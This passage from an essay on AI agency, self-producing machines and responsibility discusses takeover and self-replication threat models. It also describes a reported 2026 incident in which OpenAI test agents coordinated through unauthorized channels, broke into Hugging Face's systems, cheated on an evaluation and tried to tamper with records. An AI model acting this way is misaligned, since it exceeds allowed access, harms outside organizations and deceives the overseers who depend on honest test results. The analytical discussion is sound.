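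If a machine needs people to supply its parts, they can stop it by refusing to repair it. But this is slow, and it works only if they are willing to refuse. A company that ships all its orders by robot might keep repairing the robots even after they had caused harm.

### Can other technology do as much harm?

One reply to Taylor is that technology can corrupt people's values without producing itself. Automation works best when a goal is easy to measure, such as how long people stay on a website or whether a message persuades them. Nobody knows how to measure whether someone's values have changed for the better, so machines may get much better at changing values than at protecting them. Suppose a program could produce the most convincing arguments for any conclusion and any audience. If it corrupted the people holding Taylor's gun, the gun would be about as dangerous as one with an alien soul.

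Taylor answers that it is hard to corrupt people's values without also damaging their judgement and general competence. People who avoided such influences would then be more competent than those who did not, and could oppose them. This seems too optimistic, because people with terrible values have often run efficient armies and governments.

Another reply is that an automated economy might keep growing with a fixed amount of human work. Suppose 1,000 people could supervise ten automated factories now and 10,000 later, with little loss of efficiency. This economy would still need its supervisors, so it would not be autopoietic, but it could change the world nearly as much as an autopoietic one.

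Taylor agrees that this kind of automation is a useful category, and distinguishes it from autopoiesis because it needs continual human thought, though not much. But the number of supervisors would fall from 100 per factory to one for every ten factories. Very little human judgement would remain long before the last supervisor left, so the risk would grow gradually rather than begin at that point.

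### Danger without intelligence

Taylor is concerned with machines that think, but Hossaini (2025) argues in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, which first appeared in 2019, that a self-producing machine could be dangerous with very little intelligence. He defines agency as the capacity to make independent, self-interested decisions, and points out that intelligence alone does not give anything a motive. In his view, agency comes from metabolism. Organisms capture energy, use it to make the compounds they need, and reproduce.

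Hossaini notes that evolution produced agency long before intelligence. Bees can solve number problems without any concept of number by scanning targets with flight movements that make counting easy. Simple machines can also do more than their designs suggest. In 1998, researchers described a crude robot with a simple neural network that learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects. Hossaini argues that if such a robot could make its own replacements, it could spread like zebra mussels, an invasive shellfish, and do widespread harm.

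He calls such machines "biodigital agents" and suggests several precautions:

- *Engineering standards* would limit the ability of machines to seek energy directly from their surroundings.
- *Energy audits* of digital systems would look for agents that had emerged without anyone designing them.
- *Containment plans* would borrow methods from the control of epidemics.

Hossaini also gives smallpox as an example of something that spreads and does harm without intelligence. But earlier in the paper he says that viruses are not alive because they cannot process energy outside a cell. Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people by using the machinery of their cells. So something that copies itself can do enormous harm without being an agent in Hossaini's sense, and a machine might do the same by using hardware that people had built.

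His precautions focus too much on energy for the same reason. A solar-powered garden lamp gets energy directly from its surroundings but is harmless. A program that copied itself onto rented computers would run on electricity somebody had paid for, so an energy audit might find nothing unusual. Limits on copying would address that danger more directly.

### Would a self-maintaining AI evolve?

A further argument predicts what would become of an AI that could keep itself in existence without people or any other organic life. It has five steps:

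1. Hardware wears out, so the AI has to keep making new parts.
2. The parts and the code they store vary, and some variants are better than others at getting themselves maintained and copied.
3. Those variants become more common. Even a single AI therefore evolves, because it consists of a population of parts.
4. Hardware and human bodies need different conditions. Making chips, for example, involves melting silicon at about 1,400°C, and hardware can withstand temperatures and pressures that would kill a person. Evolution therefore favours changes to the world that suit hardware, which eventually make it unlivable for humans.
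5. No control system can prevent this, because it cannot track all the variants and everything they do.

Supporters of the argument do not expect such an AI within the next few years. They think that once one existed, humans would die out within a few hundred years, but they have not calculated how fast the evolution would happen.

Critics reply that computers already copy software almost perfectly. An AI could keep several copies of its core program and correct any copy that changed, so that its goals stayed fixed while it learned about everything else. Selection might then be too weak to show effects before the sun died.

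Supporters answer that this works only for code that is supposed to stay the same. An AI that keeps learning changes its own code, so there is no fixed original to compare it with. A change that looks harmless in one part may also cause harm when that part interacts with others.

The argument's weakest step is from the claim that selection will occur to the claim that it will be strong. Among trillions of variants, some will almost certainly have an advantage, but that advantage may be too small to matter if the AI corrects most errors. In Hintze's experiments with self-replicating language models, evolution stopped in the populations whose copies became exact. However, those models copied only files, and the argument is also about hardware.

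Self-production matters here because it affects who selects which parts get made. When people make the parts, a chip that fails its tests does not go into the next product, and a chip that nobody buys goes out of production. If machines made all their own parts, a part could spread without being useful to anyone.

### Tools instead of agents

If machines that produce themselves are especially dangerous, one response is not to build them, as Bruiger (2021) recommends in *The Value Alignment Problem*. He holds that only autopoietic systems are agents, and that an agent's one final goal is its own existence. Unlike a tool, which obeys commands automatically, an agent decides whether to obey based on its own needs.

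Bruiger therefore prefers tools that each do a particular task, and programs that people consult before making their own decisions. He draws on a proposal by the engineer K. Eric Drexler to provide general intelligence as a collection of services rather than as a single agent. A household robot could make coffee and do many other jobs, but a voice-activated coffee maker makes coffee just as well with less risk. Bruiger admits that it is hard to know where to stop adding functions, since the coffee maker might also order beans, manage its own water supply and control a robot that brings the coffee to bed.

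Bruiger denies that a tool would protect itself in order to do its task. A machine cannot fetch coffee while switched off, but he thinks it will not act on this fact unless someone also tells it to let nothing obstruct its goal. The parcel robot that chose upkeep had something like this instruction, because it maximized its total reward. Bruiger may be right that having a task does not by itself lead to self-preservation, but this is not very reassuring, since developers often train AI systems to get as much reward as they can.

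He also imagines someone telling IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, to improve its chess by taking over the internet or making endless copies of itself. He accepts that this could be a catastrophe, but says it would be an insane human decision, not Deep Blue's. His distinction between tools and agents helps assign blame, but it does not show that tools are safe, because the catastrophe would be just as bad. He himself leaves open whether a superintelligent system that was not an agent could pose a serious threat.

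### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several models, with some of its usual safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI, the models communicated through unauthorized channels, got internet access and entered other organizations' systems. OpenAI says these actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

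*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a multi-day attack that agents coordinated on an unapproved message board. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, carried out the investigation at OpenAI's offices. A short summary with the same title (Greenblatt, 2026) puts the number of agents at about 1,200, each in its own test environment. Within four hours, they had found a way to cheat that worked throughout the test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheating, and also tried to tamper with records.

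The agents do not seem to have wanted to harm Hugging Face. OpenAI said they acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem" (Fortune, 2026). Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, concluded that the agent his company observed was exploring what it could do, and doing so fairly cautiously.

None of these agents made its own parts, and the aims that investigators attributed to them did not involve survival. But they kept working towards a result for days, shared what they learned and looked for ways around obstacles. This counts as action under the accounts that define agency by feedback or goal-directed behaviour. Jaeger considers "AI agent" a misnomer and could still call them algorithms, but someone trying to stop the attack would have had to ask what the algorithms were trying to achieve and what they might try next.

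The incident is strong evidence against the view that a system has to produce itself to be dangerous in the way agents are. One reason people fear agents is that they pursue goals by finding means that nobody chose for them, and these agents did so. They were also much like the tools Bruiger recommends, since people had started them for a particular test. He could fairly answer that his tools would have much narrower abilities. But then safety would come from limiting what a system can do, regardless of who made its parts.

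The incident does not settle whether the agents had goals of their own. Their standard of success came from a test that people had designed. But the researchers wanted to find out what the models could do, and cheating made the test less useful for that purpose. Success by the test's standard would therefore have worked against the researchers' aim. Those who tie norms to survival can reply, as they would about the Go program, that the agents had nothing to lose.

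It is also unclear how many agents there were in the philosophical sense. Tomczyk's idea that a group can be an agent is easier to apply here than to a queue, since the group pursued a common aim through its messages. The messages kept the joint project going, but OpenAI's computers kept the agents running.

The investigators spent only six days on site. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a fuller investigation of such an incident should cover questions such as whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. If training did reinforce the behaviour, that would help to explain why the agents cheated, but it would not show that they didn't act, since a trained sheepdog still acts.

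### Who is responsible?

In *Could Artificial Intelligence (AI) Become a Responsible Agent*, Noble and Noble (2025) argue that only agents can be responsible for anything. If a book is misleading or a machine doesn't work properly, we blame the people who made it. Noble and Noble call an AI "simply a tool" if it merely obeys us or if we can predict it entirely.

Noble and Noble base agency on the way organisms use chance, and their main example is the immune system. When it meets an unfamiliar invader, it greatly increases the mutation rate in a small region of the DNA that codes for antibodies. This produces many new antibodies, one of which may fit the invader well enough to neutralize it. They suggest that organisms make choices in a similar way, by generating options partly at random and then checking which fits the problem. A choice can then be unpredictable and still make sense. They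 think a program with a random step does not choose in this way, because people put the step there. Organisms, in contrast, use chance at every level, from single molecules to social life.

OpenAI's agents do not fit easily into this scheme. They did not merely obey, and OpenAI did not fully predict what they would do, so they were not tools by either measure, even if they did not use chance as organisms do. It is also hard to see why using chance should make anything responsible. Noble and Noble say that bacteria use chance too, but nobody holds bacteria responsible for an infection. Responsibility seems to require something more, such as the ability to understand reasons and respond to blame.

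Soto and Sonnenschein also hold people responsible, concluding that any harm AI does would be "totally attributable" to the humans who design and use it.

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List tentatively defends the contrary view that, under certain conditions, AI systems could bear responsibility themselves, as corporate entities can. He compares AI systems with organizations because both can be non-human agents that pursue goals and affect society. We may hold a bank responsible for misleading its customers, as well as the employees who misled them, and the bank can be responsible without producing itself.

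The comparison is less helpful for today's AI systems. A bank can pay compensation, and its managers can understand a court's judgment and change its policies. A language model has no money unless someone gives it an account, and it may keep no record of a promise after a session ends. A model with money and a lasting memory would be more like a bank.

A machine that acts might still have an excuse for what it does. If its designers determined the beliefs and desires behind its choices, it would be like a person who had been secretly manipulated, and we would mostly blame the manipulator. The excuse gets weaker as the designers' influence becomes more general. Parents influence their children's values, for example, but we still hold the children responsible for what they do as adults.

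The makers and users of a machine can be responsible for harm it causes whether or not the machine is an agent. A dog's owner may have to pay when the dog bites someone, even though the owner didn't do the biting. Much depends on what the owner knew and could have done about it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. This is an equally good reason to hold the company responsible whether or not the models were agents.

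The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, believes OpenAI had "no malicious intent". It adds that the incident is likely to raise questions about liability. Delangue's remark does not answer those questions, because a company can be careless without being malicious.

Responsibility is harder to assign when the user and the maker are different. Suppose a small firm asks an AI agent to speed up its deliveries, and the agent breaks into a supplier's computers to move the firm's orders to the front of the queue. The firm chose the goal but may have had no reason to expect a break-in, while the developer could have tested the agent for such behaviour. Holding the agent responsible as well would do little for the supplier, because the agent has no assets to pay for the damage.

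A machine that produced itself would make responsibility even harder to assign. After many generations, the machine that did the damage might have a design that no person had ever seen, let alone chosen. The people who built the first machine could not be responsible for every detail of what followed, but they would still be responsible for releasing it, as someone would be for putting zebra mussels in a lake.
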